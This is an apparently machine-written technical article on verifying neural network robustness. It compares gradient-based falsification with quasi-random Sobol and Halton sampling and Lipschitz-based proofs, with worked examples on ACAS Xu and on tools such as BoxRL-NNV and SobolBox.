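# Quasi-random, certified and gradient-free search for verifying neural network robustness

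## Quantified properties and the usual gradient search

Neural network verification checks whether a trained network behaves as it should on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Earlier certification work on one aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out in *Reluplex* (2017), even that many tests cannot rule out a fault in a network with continuous inputs, because the fault may lie between two tested points.

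A quantified property is a statement of the form "for every input x in region P, the output f(x) satisfies Q". The name comes from logic, where "for every" is a quantifier. An input in P whose output does not satisfy Q is called a counterexample, or violation. Searching for one is falsification, and proving that none exists is verification. A single counterexample refutes the property, but failing to find one does not prove it.

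Most falsifiers use the gradient to find which small change to the input brings the output closest to a violation, make that change and repeat. This takes little compute and often succeeds, but it can miss violations, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. Other methods spread sample points evenly over the input region, choose new points using only the network's outputs, or compute a proven bound on the worst case.

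### Two standard properties

Local robustness means that an image classifier gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from those of a correctly classified image x₀ by at most a small number ε. These images form a box in which pixel i runs from x₀ᵢ − ε to x₀ᵢ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1 so that only valid images remain. If the classifier has one output per class and x₀ belongs to class y, output y must be at least as large as every other output throughout the box. Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, give a small example with a handwritten seven of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = 0.1. Their search took about a second to find an image in that 784-dimensional box with a different label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a much larger case, a benchmark on an ImageNet classifier in which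 some properties let all 150,528 input values vary at once.

Some authors define robustness differently, requiring that the output vector move by at most δ when the input moves by at most ε. A network can fail this requirement even if no label changes. Properties about two inputs also fit the general form if x stands for the pair. An example is the fairness condition that two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender get the same label.

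The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic filled a lookup table of over 2 GB, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has five inputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total (a ReLU outputs max(0, z) for an input z). The five outputs score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

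Property 2 of this benchmark concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. "Clear of conflict" must then never have the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. Katz and colleagues define this situation as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. The other inputs can take any value in their ranges. The networks take scaled inputs. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, gives the scaled limits for property 1, which has the same precondition.

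| Input | Range in property 2 | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| Angle to intruder | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's heading | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The box takes up about one five-thousandth of the full input space. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives a different version, which puts the 60 feet per second in the vector of lower bounds, whereas in the benchmark it is an upper bound.

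Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 of the networks and found counterexamples on 35. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. A counterexample shows that a network violates the property as written, but not that the property was the right one to require. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* covers all 45 networks and reports 39 violations, four proofs and two timeouts.

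### Turning a property into a score

Searching for a violation requires a region to search and a number that measures how close an input is to violating the requirement.

The precondition defines the region to search. Flinkow and colleagues start from conditions of the form "this input lies between l and u", each of which defines a box, and translate "and" into intersection and "or" into union. A union of boxes is generally not a box, but a search can take the boxes one at a time. For example, ACAS Xu property 6 allows the intruder's angle to lie between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, which gives two boxes. Conditions that relate one input to another do not fit this form. In Flinkow and colleagues' case study of a gliding drone, the original limits on the drone's height depend on its horizontal position, and a box can only approximate that region.

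The requirement gives a score s(x) that is positive exactly when x is a counterexample, so the property holds if and only if the maximum of s over the region is at most zero. For a single comparison t ≤ t′, the score is t − t′. An input violates "A and B" if it violates either part, so the combined score is the larger of the two parts' scores. An input violates "A or B" only if it violates both parts, so the combined score is the smaller of the two.

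For local robustness, which is an "and" over all the wrong classes, this gives

s(x) = max over j ≠ y of (fⱼ(x) − f_y(x)).

Property 2 is an "or". Write y₀ for the clear-of-conflict output and y₁ to y₄ for the rest. At least one of the four must be as large as y₀, so

s(x) = min over j of (y₀ − yⱼ).

Under the strict reading of property 2, a tie for the highest score is a violation, but here it gives s = 0 and counts as harmless.

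*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), a system for training and querying networks with logical constraints, uses a different translation. The resulting loss is never negative and equals zero exactly when the constraint holds.

| Requirement | Max/min score | DL2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | t − t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| A and B | max(s_A, s_B) | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | min(s_A, s_B) | L(A) · L(B) |

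A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, so it behaves like "and", while a product is zero if any factor is, so it behaves like "or". Flinkow and colleagues' overview of such logics has the two reversed, and a small calculation with property 2 shows that this cannot be right. If clear of conflict scores 10 and the other advisories score 12, 9, 8 and 7, the requirement holds because 12 is larger than 10. The max/min score is the smallest of −2, 1, 2 and 3, which is −2. The DL2 terms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their product is correctly 0, whereas their sum is 6, which would wrongly indicate a violation. If the 12 drops to 9.9, the requirement fails, the max/min score becomes 0.1 and the product becomes 0.6.

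The DL2 loss of the requirement is positive exactly at counterexamples, so it meets the definition of a score. But it is zero at and around every input that satisfies the requirement with some margin, so a search there has no gradient to follow. Fischer and colleagues therefore negate the requirement and minimise the loss of the negation until it reaches zero. In the example, the negated requirement says that all four other scores lie below 10. Its loss is 12 − 10 = 2, and minimising it lowers the 12 and raises the 10. Pham and colleagues do the same, and add a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁹ to strict comparisons so that a tie does not count as a solution. The training objective of Flinkow and colleagues, as they write it, maximises the loss of the requirement itself. With DL2, the search then has no gradient at any starting point that satisfies the requirement with some margin. The max/min score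 avoids this problem because it keeps its sign and size on both sides of zero.

A few extra layers can also compute the score inside the network, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). MathWorks handles property 2 this way. Any tool that can bound the output of a ReLU network can then bound the score directly.

### A lower and an upper bound

Let s* be the maximum score over the region. Every input that a search evaluates scores at most s*, so the best score found so far is a lower bound on s*. A proof method produces an upper bound U and guarantees that no input in the region scores more than U, so s* ≤ U.

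The property is proven false once the lower bound rises above zero, and proven true once the upper bound falls to zero or below. Until then, it is undecided. Further searching can raise the lower bound, but a negative lower bound does not prove the property true or false, whether it is −0.001 or −100.

No method is likely to close the gap quickly in every case. A text on verification from the University of Pennsylvania notes that the problem is NP-complete for linear constraints on inputs and outputs, by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses such a reduction to turn random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Half of its 100 formulas have one. A search that quickly found every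 existing counterexample would also solve those formulas quickly.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual gradient search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the score, which is the same as descending its negative.) For a box it works like this:

1. Pick a starting point in the box, usually at random.
2. Run the network forward to get s(x). If it is positive, stop, because x is a counterexample.
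3. Run the network backward to get the gradient, that is, the rate at which s changes with each input.
4. Move each input by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the score: xᵢ ← xᵢ + η · sign(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient. An input with gᵢ = 0 stays where it is.
5. If an input has left its range, put it back at the nearest end. This is the projection.
6. Go back to step 2. After T steps without success, start again from a new random point, up to R starts in all.

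The search takes at most about T times R forward and backward passes, and the highest score it finds at any step is a lower bound on s*.

Fischer and colleagues give a reason for using projection instead of adding "x lies in the box" to the loss as another term. The input and output terms would differ in magnitude, and gradient methods tend to optimize one greedily and neglect the other. Projection satisfies the input condition exactly at every step, so the gradient is needed only for the output condition.

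The step size matters a good deal, and it should scale with the width of each side of the box. In the scaled box for property 2, the two angles each have a range of width 1 and the two speeds each have a range of width 0.05. A single step of 0.05 would carry a speed across its whole range, while an angle would need 20 such steps. Flinkow and colleagues use a modified version of AutoPGD, a variant of PGD, because plain PGD depends heavily on its settings.

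With reasonable settings, PGD is a strong attack. Flinkow and colleagues trained a digit classifier in the ordinary way and checked whether its output could move by more than 0.05 when pixels changed by up to 0.3. A single random point from that range violated the requirement on about 14% of test images, while PGD found a violation on more than 99%. For one property of the drone controller, which has only six inputs, random sampling found violations in 3% of cases and PGD in 66%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because PGD took many steps from many starting points, while random sampling used only one point, but it still shows why gradient search became the default. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline in the 2026 competition, runs PGD and then attempts a proof.

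### Where the gradient misleads

Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum near its starting point, even if there are higher ones elsewhere. If it reaches a violation from a fraction p of the input box, then R independent random starts find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R. When p is 0.001, about 700 starts are needed for a 50% chance of success. Because p isn't known in advance, a search that finds no violation doesn't show how many more starts would have been enough.

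Several of the competition's benchmarks consist of problems on which PGD has already failed. One, a set of transformer-based image classifiers, excludes every instance in which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a violation. Another, on power grids, uses perturbation sizes and error limits that were tuned until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. SoundnessBench contains deliberately planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. It is therefore direct evidence that PGD can miss violations that exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens on networks that weren't designed to hide them.

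A flat region has no uphill direction. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so if every path from input to score passes through a unit in that state, the gradient is zero. Translating the property into a loss can also create flat regions. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the point (1, 1) in the unit square. An older translation, Probabilistic Soft Logic, gives the loss max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). At (0.2, 0.2), far from the target, both this loss and its gradient are zero. The DL2 loss is |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 1|, and descending it from the same point moves both coordinates toward 1.

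A gradient can also exist but be useless, a problem called masked gradients. One cause is rounding. Suppose a two-class classifier converts its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, and the raw outputs differ by 110. The true gradient of the probability is tiny but not zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller probability rounds to zero, and the computed gradient becomes zero too. Working with the raw outputs instead avoids this. Another cause is a fine ripple on top of a broad slope. The function x − 0.5 + 0.01 · sin(1000x) rises from about −0.5 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the ripple never changes its value by more than 0.01. Yet its derivative, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), is negative on about 47% of the interval, so the gradient sends the search the wrong way at nearly half of all points.

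Some models have no useful derivative. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers whose layers round values to +1 or −1. The derivative of that rounding is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. PGD therefore needs a smooth substitute for the rounding, and the substitute's gradient may point in the wrong direction. The original ACAS Xu lookup table would pose the same problem.

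Finally, the backward pass needs the network's weights, so someone who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs cannot run it. They can estimate the gradient by changing one coordinate of the input at a time, but that takes one query (one evaluation of the network at one input) per coordinate, plus one for the starting point. For the ImageNet classifier above, a single step takes 150,529 queries.

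### A bump on the unit square

A small example makes the trade-off between following the gradient and plain sampling calculable. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each run from 0 to 1, and let

f(x) = max(0, 1 − (|x₁ − a| + |x₂ − b|)/0.2),

where the centre (a, b) lies at least 0.2 from every edge. The graph is a pyramid on a flat plain. It has height 1 at the centre and falls to 0 where the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre add up to 0.2.

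This is a ReLU network with five units. Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), the four units in the first layer compute ReLU(x₁ − a), ReLU(a − x₁), ReLU(x₂ − b) and ReLU(b − x₂). The fifth adds their outputs, multiplies the sum by 5, subtracts the result from 1 and applies the last ReLU.

The property is f(x) ≤ 0.5 everywhere on the square, so the score is s(x) = f(x) − 0.5. The property is false, since s reaches 0.5 at the centre. A diamond whose corners are a distance r from its centre has area 2r². The base of the pyramid is a diamond with r = 0.2, so the gradient is non-zero on 8% of the square. Violations fill the inner diamond with r = 0.1, which covers 2%.

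In this example, PGD runs from ten random starts, taking 20 steps of size 0.02 from each. Starts on the slope reach a violation well within 20 steps, but starts on the plain never move because the gradient there is zero. The chance that at least one start lands on the slope is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. If none does, PGD finishes with a lower bound of −0.5, which is 1 below the true maximum.

Drawing 200 points uniformly at random uses the same number of forward passes and no backward passes. The probability that at least one point is a violation is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. On average, four of the 200 points are violations, while only 0.8 of the ten PGD starts land on the slope. Because each start takes 20 steps, the two averages would be equal only if the slope covered 20 times as much of the square as the violations, or 40%.

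The bump example is designed to favour sampling. It has only two inputs, violations are not especially rare, and the gradient is zero over most of the square. The result also depends on PGD spending all 20 steps at a start where the gradient is zero. A version that abandoned such starts immediately could try many more, and would almost certainly succeed within 200 steps. But this fix fails if the plain rises by as little as 0.001 per unit of distance from the centre, because every start then has a non-zero gradient, and those outside the pyramid climb steadily away from it.

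An example that favours PGD is just as easy to build. In this one, the output is the average of 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and the property requires it to be at most 0.9. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so 20 steps of 0.05 carry every input to 1 from any start, and a typical random start crosses 0.9 after about a dozen. A uniform sample has an average close to 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, puts the probability of reaching 0.9 at no more than e⁻³², or about one in 10¹⁴. With 200 samples, the chance of finding a violation is below three in a trillion.

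## Quasi-random sampling of the input region

Random sampling found the bump on the unit square, but it spreads its points unevenly. With eight random points, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the square's four quadrants gets none. Quasi-random sampling uses a fixed rule to place new points in the gaps between earlier ones. Like random sampling, it needs only the network's outputs.

Covering the region evenly also limits how far any input can be from a tested one. If the score cannot change too fast between inputs, a finite set of samples can therefore prove that the network is robust across the whole region. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so such proofs are practical only when there are few dimensions.

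### Building the points by hand

The usual constructions work in the unit cube, where every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. To sample another box, the formula l + u(h − l) maps each coordinate u to that input's range, which runs from l to h. In the scaled box for property 2, a first coordinate of 1/2 becomes a distance of 0.63993.

A Halton sequence assigns a different prime number p to each coordinate. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes how to compute each coordinate of the i-th point by writing i in base p and placing its digits in reverse order after the radix point. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3 it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. Point 6 of the two-dimensional sequence with primes 2 and 3 is therefore (3/8, 2/9).

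A Sobol sequence uses base 2 for every coordinate but gives each coordinate its own list of binary fractions, called direction numbers. In two dimensions the lists begin 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.1, 0.11, 0.101. For point i, a 1 in the kth binary digit of i, counting from the right, selects the kth number in each list. Each coordinate is the sum of its selected numbers, added digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For example, the index 3 is 11 in binary, which selects the first two numbers in each list. For the first coordinate, 0.10 and 0.01 give 0.11, or 3/4. For the second, 0.10 and 0.11 give 0.01, or 1/4.

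| i | Base 2 | Base 3 | Halton point | Sobol point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | (1/4, 2/3) | (1/4, 3/4) |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | (3/4, 1/9) | (3/4, 1/4) |
| 4 | 100 | 11 | (1/8, 4/9) | (1/8, 5/8) |
| 5 | 101 | 12 | (5/8, 7/9) | (5/8, 1/8) |
| 6 | 110 | 20 | (3/8, 2/9) | (3/8, 3/8) |
| 7 | 111 | 21 | (7/8, 5/9) | (7/8, 7/8) |

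Dividing the square into eight equal rectangles, in an 8 by 1, 4 by 2, 2 by 4 or 1 by 8 pattern, puts exactly one of the eight Sobol points in each rectangle. (A point on a shared edge belongs to the rectangle above it or to its right.) The first 2ᵏ Sobol points in two dimensions have the same property for every k.

Halton points cover the input region less evenly as the number of inputs grows, because later coordinates use larger primes. The 29th and 30th coordinates use 109 and 113. For the first 108 points after zero, the i-th point has the values i/109 and i/113 in these coordinates, which are almost equal. Plotted in these two coordinates, the points lie along a diagonal and leave the rest of the square empty.

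Latin hypercube sampling is partly random. To draw N points, it divides each axis into N equal intervals and places the points so that every interval on every axis contains exactly one. The pairing of intervals across axes is random, and so is each point's position within its intervals. This covers each input evenly, but may not cover combinations of inputs evenly. In the unit square, for example, all N points could lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each would then differ from the corner (0, 1) by at least 0.5 in one coordinate or the other, so none would be closer to that corner than a single point in the middle of the square. N must also be fixed in advance, whereas a Halton or Sobol search can continue to the next point.

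### Discrepancy and covering radius

Discrepancy measures how evenly a set of points fills the cube. The discrepancy D is the largest difference, over all axis-parallel boxes in the cube, between the fraction of points inside a box and the box's volume. For an empty box, this difference equals the volume, so every box with a volume greater than D contains at least one sample point.

In the bump example, the violations fill a diamond that contains a square of side 0.1 and area 0.01. Any sample with a discrepancy below 0.01 therefore includes a violation. By the rectangle property, the first 1,024 Sobol points include one in each cell of a 32 by 32 grid. A square of side 0.1 always contains a whole cell of this grid, so at least one of those points is a violation. But 200 random points find a violation with 98% probability, and 1,024 random points fail about once in a billion tries. Sobol points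 therefore guarantee finding a violation here, but they don't make the search noticeably faster.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the violation region. Suppose the violations fill a diagonal strip where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.05. The strip covers almost 10% of the square, but the largest axis-parallel box inside it covers only 0.25%.

The covering radius is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. The maximum norm is a convenient way to measure this distance. It takes the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the points within distance r of a sample form a cube with sides of length 2r.

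A set of points can have a low discrepancy but a large covering radius, or the reverse. The eight Sobol points in the table have a discrepancy of 0.36 and a covering radius of 0.31, reached for example at (1, 9/16) on the right edge. The nine centres of a 3 by 3 grid have a higher discrepancy, 0.56, because the smallest square around them contains all the points but only 4/9 of the area. But their covering radius is only 0.17. Even a 2 by 2 grid, with half as many points as the Sobol set, has a smaller covering radius than that set, at 0.25.

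A low discrepancy D limits the covering radius. If no sample lies within r of some point, the part of the surrounding cube inside the region is empty. That part has sides of at least r even when the point is in a corner, so rᵈ ≤ D in d dimensions. With 30 inputs this limit is weak, because a discrepancy of one in a million guarantees only r ≤ 0.63, while a single sample at the centre already gives a covering radius of 0.5.

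### Averages and maxima converge at different rates

Quasi-random points are known largely for estimating averages. With N random points, the typical error of an estimated average shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many points. With quasi-random points, the error is at most V · D, where V measures how much the function varies and D is the discrepancy of the points. For Halton and Sobol sequences, D is at most a constant times (log N)ᵈ/N, which eventually shrinks much faster than N^(−1/2) when the number of inputs d is fixed. Harald Niederreiter's *Random Number Generation and Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* (1992) is a standard reference for these results and for the different rate that applies to estimating maxima.

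With 30 inputs, (log N)³⁰/N grows until N reaches about 10¹³ and only then starts to shrink. Quasi-random averages are often accurate at much smaller N, but this formula doesn't explain why.

A falsifier looks for the maximum of the score, and a violation in a tiny part of the region barely changes the average. For a maximum, the error depends on the covering radius. Cubes with sides of length 2r around the N samples must together cover the whole region, which has volume 1. This requires N(2r)ᵈ ≥ 1, or

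r ≥ ½ · N^(−1/d).

Even with the best arrangement of points, halving the radius takes about four times as many points with two inputs, 32 times as many with five and a billion times as many with 30.

| Inputs | Smallest possible covering radius with a million points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 0.32 |
| 784 | 0.491 |
| 21,201 | 0.4997 |

With 784 inputs, as in the handwritten-digit example, a million points therefore cover the region hardly better than one point at the centre.

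Random points come close to this limit. Divide the cube into K equal cells and draw K(ln K + 3) random points. Each cell stays empty with probability at most e⁻³/K, so the chance that any cell is empty is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. A grid can fill every cell with K points, so random sampling needs ln K + 3 times as many, or about 17 times as many for a million cells. Since the radius scales as N^(−1/d), 17 times as many points changes the radius by a factor of about 1.8 with five inputs and 1.1 with 30. The radius may grow by up to another factor of two because a random point can lie anywhere in its cell, not just at the centre.

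Quasi-random points have a large advantage over random ones for computing averages, but not for finding a maximum. They avoid the gaps that random sampling leaves by chance, but the number of points needed still grows exponentially with the input dimension.

### Turning samples into a proof

Suppose the score has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. Let x* be an input with the highest score in the region and xᵢ its nearest sample. The distance between them is at most the covering radius r, so

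s(x*) ≤ s(xᵢ) + L · r ≤ best sampled score + L · r.

The right-hand side is an upper bound U, so the property holds if U is zero or less. L and r must use the same distance metric, and if each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, L must be defined for the rescaled inputs.

A safe version of the bump shows how many points this takes. Lower the peak from 1 to 0.25 and keep the base unchanged:

f(x) = 0.25 · max(0, 1 − (|x₁ − a| + |x₂ − b|)/0.2).

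The requirement is still f(x) ≤ 0.5, so the property is now true. When one input moves by h, f changes by at most 0.25h/0.2 = 1.25h. In the maximum norm both inputs can move by h at once, so L = 2.5. No sampled score can exceed −0.25. With a covering radius of 0.1, the score anywhere in the square is at most 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 above the highest sampled score, so the upper bound is at most zero. A 5 by 5 grid with points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on each axis has this radius, so 25 queries prove the property for every input in the square, wherever the centre of the bump lies. With Sobol points, 256 are guaranteed to give a small enough radius, because the rectangle property places one in each cell of a 16 by 16 grid.

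If L stays at 2.5, a grid over d inputs needs 5ᵈ points, which is 3,125 for five inputs and about 10²¹ for 30. At a billion queries per second, 10²¹ queries would take about 30,000 years. L also usually grows with the number of inputs. A five-input bump that sums five distances has L = 6.25, so the radius must be at most 0.04. The grid then needs 13 points per axis, or 371,293 in total.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

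Multiplying together the largest possible amplification of each layer gives a valid L. In the maximum norm, a layer amplifies a change by at most the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one of its units, and ReLUs never amplify a change.

In the safe bump network, each of the four first-layer units has a single weight of 1 or −1, so the first layer's factor is 1. The last unit multiplies each of the four outputs by −1.25, so its factor is 4 × 1.25 = 5. The product of the two factors is 5, twice the true value. It is an overestimate because it counts ReLU(x₁ − a) and ReLU(a − x₁) as both rising at their maximum rate at once, although one rises only when the other is zero or falling. The bound L = 5 is valid but requires a radius of 0.05, so the proof takes 100 grid points instead of 25.

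The overestimates multiply across layers, so they can grow quickly in deeper networks. The ACAS Xu networks have seven layers of weights, so if each layer's factor were twice as large as necessary, L would be 2⁷ = 128 times too large. With five inputs, the number of points would rise by a factor of 128⁵, or about 34 billion.

The proof can't use an estimate of L taken from the steepest slope between any two samples, because that slope is only a lower bound on L and the proof needs an upper bound. For example, if the original bump, with a peak of 1, is centred at (0.4, 0.4), the four nearest points of the same 5 by 5 grid lie exactly on its edge, so all 25 outputs are zero. The estimated L is then zero too, which gives an "upper bound" of −0.5 on the score, although the true maximum is 0.5. With the correct L = 10, the bound is −0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 0.5, which correctly leaves the property unproven.

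### Sampling a driving scene

A camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values, so covering all possible images evenly is infeasible. Dreossi and colleagues studied an emergency braking system that uses such images, and reduced the problem to three numbers. They started from pictures of a desert highway and varied only a car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and an image generator turns every point in the resulting cube into a picture.

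They sampled 1,000 points from a lattice. For a sample of m points, the first coordinate of point i is i/m, and the others are the fractional parts of i times fixed irrational numbers. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road. Inception-v3 did better overall, but the sample included an isolated failure at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), surrounded by correctly classified pictures. A thousand points in three dimensions have a covering radius of at least 0.05, so other isolated failures could easily lie between them.

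Dreossi and colleagues then interpolated between the samples to predict where each classifier fails. On 300 random test pictures, the prediction differed from the classifier's answer in 8.7% of cases for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. These predictions help in choosing where to search next, but they cannot prove robustness, because a label jumps from "car" to "no car" and so has no Lipschitz constant. A proof would have to use the continuous outputs from which the classifier picks its label.

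A misclassified picture also does not always cause a crash. To find out which misclassifications matter, they simulated the braking system once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong. Only the starting speeds and distances at which the two simulations end differently need a closer look. One such case starts at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from a stationary car. The simulation ended in a collision when the classifier was given a dark picture of a car in the middle of the road, but not when the car was at the side of the road. The isolated Inception-v3 failure was harmless because it corresponded to a distance of 4.88 metres, and the system relies on the classifier only beyond 30 metres.

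A second case study used Halton points and a grid to test a small network that detects cows in a driving simulator. The network had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images. The samples included a cluster of misclassified pictures and an isolated one, and most simulations that used misclassified pictures ended in a collision with the cow.

In both studies, reducing the input to three numbers makes sampling feasible but also changes the property being verified. Even a check of the whole cube would cover only pictures that the generator can produce from those numbers.

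### BoxRL-NNV: samples, local search and a logic solver

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a sampling tool can work on them directly. Das (2025), in *BoxRL-NNV*, describes one that runs on an ordinary processor and treats the network as a black box:

1. Draw 20 Latin hypercube points per input, or 100 for ACAS Xu. The tool uses a variant that also spreads the points more evenly across combinations of inputs.
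2. Run the network at each point and look for regions where an output may reach its highest or lowest value.
3. Refine the most promising candidates with L-BFGS-B, a local optimizer that stays inside the box and uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature.
4. Pass the resulting range of each output to Z3, a solver for logical formulas, together with the conditions for a violation. If no combination of values within the ranges meets the conditions, answer "holds".
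5. Otherwise, check whether any of the original samples is a violation. If so, answer "violated" and return that input. If not, answer "unknown".

Das ran it on ten properties for each of five ACAS Xu networks. The 50 runs took 319 seconds in total and gave 20 "holds", 15 "violated" and 15 "unknown" answers.

A "violated" answer comes with an input that anyone can check, but a "holds" answer can be wrong. The ranges in step 4 contain only the values that the search found, and the true range of an output can be wider. Suppose that for property 2 the highest clear-of-conflict score found is 10.0 and the lowest weak-left score found is 10.5. Clear of conflict can't have the highest score within these ranges, so Z3 correctly finds no violation within them. But an input that the search missed might give clear of conflict a score of 11 and every other advisory a lower score, which would violate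 the property.

With five inputs, 100 samples leave large gaps where such an input could lie. The region contains 243 points whose coordinates are all 0, ½ or 1. Any two of them differ by at least ½ in some coordinate, so each sample can be less than ¼ away from at most one of them. At least 143 of these points therefore differ from every sample by at least a quarter of the full range of some input. L-BFGS-B can climb from a sample to a better point, but like PGD it can stop at a local maximum.

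Separate ranges can also cause the opposite problem, where Z3 returns "unknown" for a property that is true, even if every range is exactly right. Two outputs may always rise and fall together, but Z3 is given only their individual ranges, so it must allow the highest value of one to occur with the lowest value of the other.

### SobolBox in 2025 and 2026

Das entered SobolBox in the 2025 competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it kept L-BFGS-B and Z3 but drew its initial points from a Sobol sequence. If the first pass was inconclusive, an optional "deep mode" used variational inference, which fits a probability distribution, to explore complicated parts of the region. The tool also saved its Sobol samples and the ranges it had computed so later runs could reuse them.

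As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the 2026 version first checks the Sobol samples for violations and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it starts from the samples with extreme outputs and combines L-BFGS-B with particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of points around the region. It also searches near the resulting optima with Sign-OPT, a method that needs only yes-or-no answers. SobolBox's stated premise is that violations are most likely near optima. This is true of optima of the score, but SobolBox looks for extremes of the network's outputs, which may lie elsewhere. For property 2, the input with the highest clear-of-conflict output may also have a high weak-left output, and the violation may occur where the clear-of-conflict output is lower.

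In the descriptions of both versions, "holds" answers are high-confidence but unsound. A separate mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs, added in 2026, never answers "holds" because a random search cannot prove that a property is true everywhere. The main mode has the same limitation, since its ranges also come from a search that may have missed values outside them. The 2026 results list two of SobolBox's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

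SobolBox returns "unknown" if more than 21,201 inputs can vary, because its table of direction numbers, compiled by Joe and Kuo, ends there. This rules out the ImageNet properties in which all 150,528 values vary. The sample's even coverage stops being useful with far fewer inputs, as the covering radii for a million points show. In a box with thousands of inputs, the Sobol sample mainly provides starting points for the optimizers.

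### Two "holds" answers that conflict with the competition

BoxRL-NNV returns "holds" for property 2 on the ACAS Xu networks 4_1 and 5_1, after about 0.75 and 0.73 seconds, but in the 2026 competition both instances appear to be violated. The digits in each network's name stand for the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation.

The table of results by Ladner and colleagues identifies each ACAS Xu instance only by number, so the network and property have to be inferred. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance* describes the networks as a 5 by 9 grid indexed by previous advisory and time. If the table goes through this grid row by row, once for each property, property 2 occupies instances 45 to 89, with network 4_1 at 72 and network 5_1 at 81. The table marks both as violated, and most of the competing tools found a violation, including SobolBox in well under a second.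 The organisers count a property as violated only if their own run of the network confirms that the submitted input violates it.

The assumed order fits other results. Instances 45 to 89 contain 39 violations, the number MathWorks reports for property 2. Under this order, network 3_3 is among the few for which the property holds, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), which lists its results by network name, also finds 3_3 safe.

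Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict. Those networks include 4_1 and 5_1, so at most one of BoxRL-NNV's two answers could be right, whatever the order of the table. The 2026 table shows violations for 34 of the same 36 networks, all except 3_3 and 4_2.

On properties 1 to 4, BoxRL-NNV returns "holds" 15 times, and 13 of these results agree with the table. This is weaker support than it seems, because violations of properties 1, 3 and 4 are rare, so a tool that always returned "holds" would usually be right about them. Property 2 is a better test because four of the five networks that Das tested violate it. BoxRL-NNV found the violation on 2_1 and 3_1 but returned "holds" on 4_1 and 5_1.

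## Search that uses only the network's outputs

Some searches use the scores from earlier queries to choose the next one, unlike a fixed random or quasi-random sample. They compute no gradients inside the network, so they also work on the ACAS Xu lookup table, on networks that round their internal values and on models whose weights are secret.

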